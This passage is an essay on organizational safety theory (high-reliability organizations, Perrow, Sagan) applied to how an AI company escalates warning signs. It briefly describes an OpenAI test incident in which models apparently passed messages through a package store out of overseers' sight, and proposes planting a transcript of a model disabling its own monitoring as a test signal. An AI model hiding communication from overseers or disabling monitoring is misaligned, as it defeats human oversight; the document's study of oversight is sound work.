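In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. One example was the aircraft carrier, where planes land on a short, moving deck and much of the crew is barely out of school. The Navy is strictly hierarchical, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing.

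Researchers in this tradition often tell the story of a sailor who lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, and reported it. The carrier sent its airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched. Afterwards the officers held a ceremony to commend the sailor. The response was probably expensive, but everyone on board learned that they could be commended for reporting a mistake.

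The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that accidents are to be expected in systems that have both *interactive complexity* (parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see) and *tight coupling* (one event follows another too quickly for people to step in). At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several small failures combined faster than the operators could work out what was happening.

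Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems have contradictory requirements, because people on the spot must be free to improvise when complexity causes surprises, yet tight coupling requires central control and drilled obedience. High-reliability researchers reply that aircraft carriers manage both, because authority moves to whoever knows most when things get busy and returns to the officers afterwards.

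OpenAI's test environment was complex in Perrow's sense, since nobody had planned for the package store to carry messages. But it was less tightly coupled than a reactor, which stays dangerously hot after operators shut it down. A company can stop a test and run it again next week, and the pause rule uses that slack. Companies have less slack once customers depend on a model all day, or when agents can do a lot of damage before anyone responds to an alert.

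The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better. No weapon had ever detonated by accident, which seemed to favor high reliability theory, but Sagan found a series of serious close calls in the records.

High-reliability researchers studied organizations chosen for having few accidents, so they couldn't tell whether less safe organizations had the same habits. Their examples included the FAA's air traffic control, which later missed the danger of a collision in Washington. Still, US airlines had gone almost sixteen years without a major crash before that collision. Perrow is probably right that some accidents will happen anyway, but the airlines' record suggests that organizations can make them much rarer.

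Sagan's later work on guards at nuclear sites contains a more practical warning. Adding guards can make a site less secure if each one relies on the others. Suppose one engineer who knows that an alert is theirs alone investigates it 90 percent of the time. If the company pages five engineers, and each investigates only 30 percent of the time because someone else probably will, the chance that at least one does is

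1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 percent.

Getting four more people up at night has left the company slightly worse off. OpenAI's rule mentions paging safety, security and research teams, so it could have this problem. It would be better to page one named person, and then a second if the first doesn't answer within five minutes.

### What a firm could measure

A firm could start by measuring how long it takes for a warning sign to get from the first person who notices it to someone who can stop the activity. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the message board in use around May 26, but the leaders responsible for the response still didn't know about it on July 5, about 40 days later.

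When a firm measures how quickly warning signs reach decision-makers, it has to include the signs that never arrive. Suppose that out of ten signs, six reach a decision-maker after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 days, and four get lost. The average delay is two days, but that leaves out the lost signs, so it is more honest to report that 60 percent arrived within a week. The firm can find some of the lost signs by searching old transcripts and tickets, as investigators in Washington did with radar data, and checking whether anyone reported the events it finds.

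An organization can also plant test signals. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An AI company could put a realistic transcript of a model disabling its own monitoring into a tester's normal work, then see whether the head of safety hears about it. The results would replace the guess, used in the earlier calculation about hand-overs, that each person passes on 70 percent of weak signs.

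If 14 of 20 planted signals arrive, the measured rate is 70 percent, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent. Planting signals at different points would be more informative. If nearly all those given to team leaders arrive but only half of those given to testers do, the firm knows to check how testers' signals are passed on. OpenAI is adding automated probes that test whether its technical controls work, and planted signals would similarly test the people who receive the alerts.

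Staff may resent being tested, and they may learn to dismiss a real sign as another drill. The firm can reduce both problems by planting only a few signals, revealing each one soon afterwards, and never using the results to punish anyone. It should also vary the signals, because people who repeatedly see the same kind of fake transcript will get good at spotting it.

Two other numbers are easy to collect: the share of warnings that got a written answer, and the number of pauses that turned out to be unnecessary. A company with no unnecessary pauses all year probably requires too much proof before it stops anything. Managers should not have targets for either number, and someone outside the teams concerned, such as an internal auditor, should do the counting.
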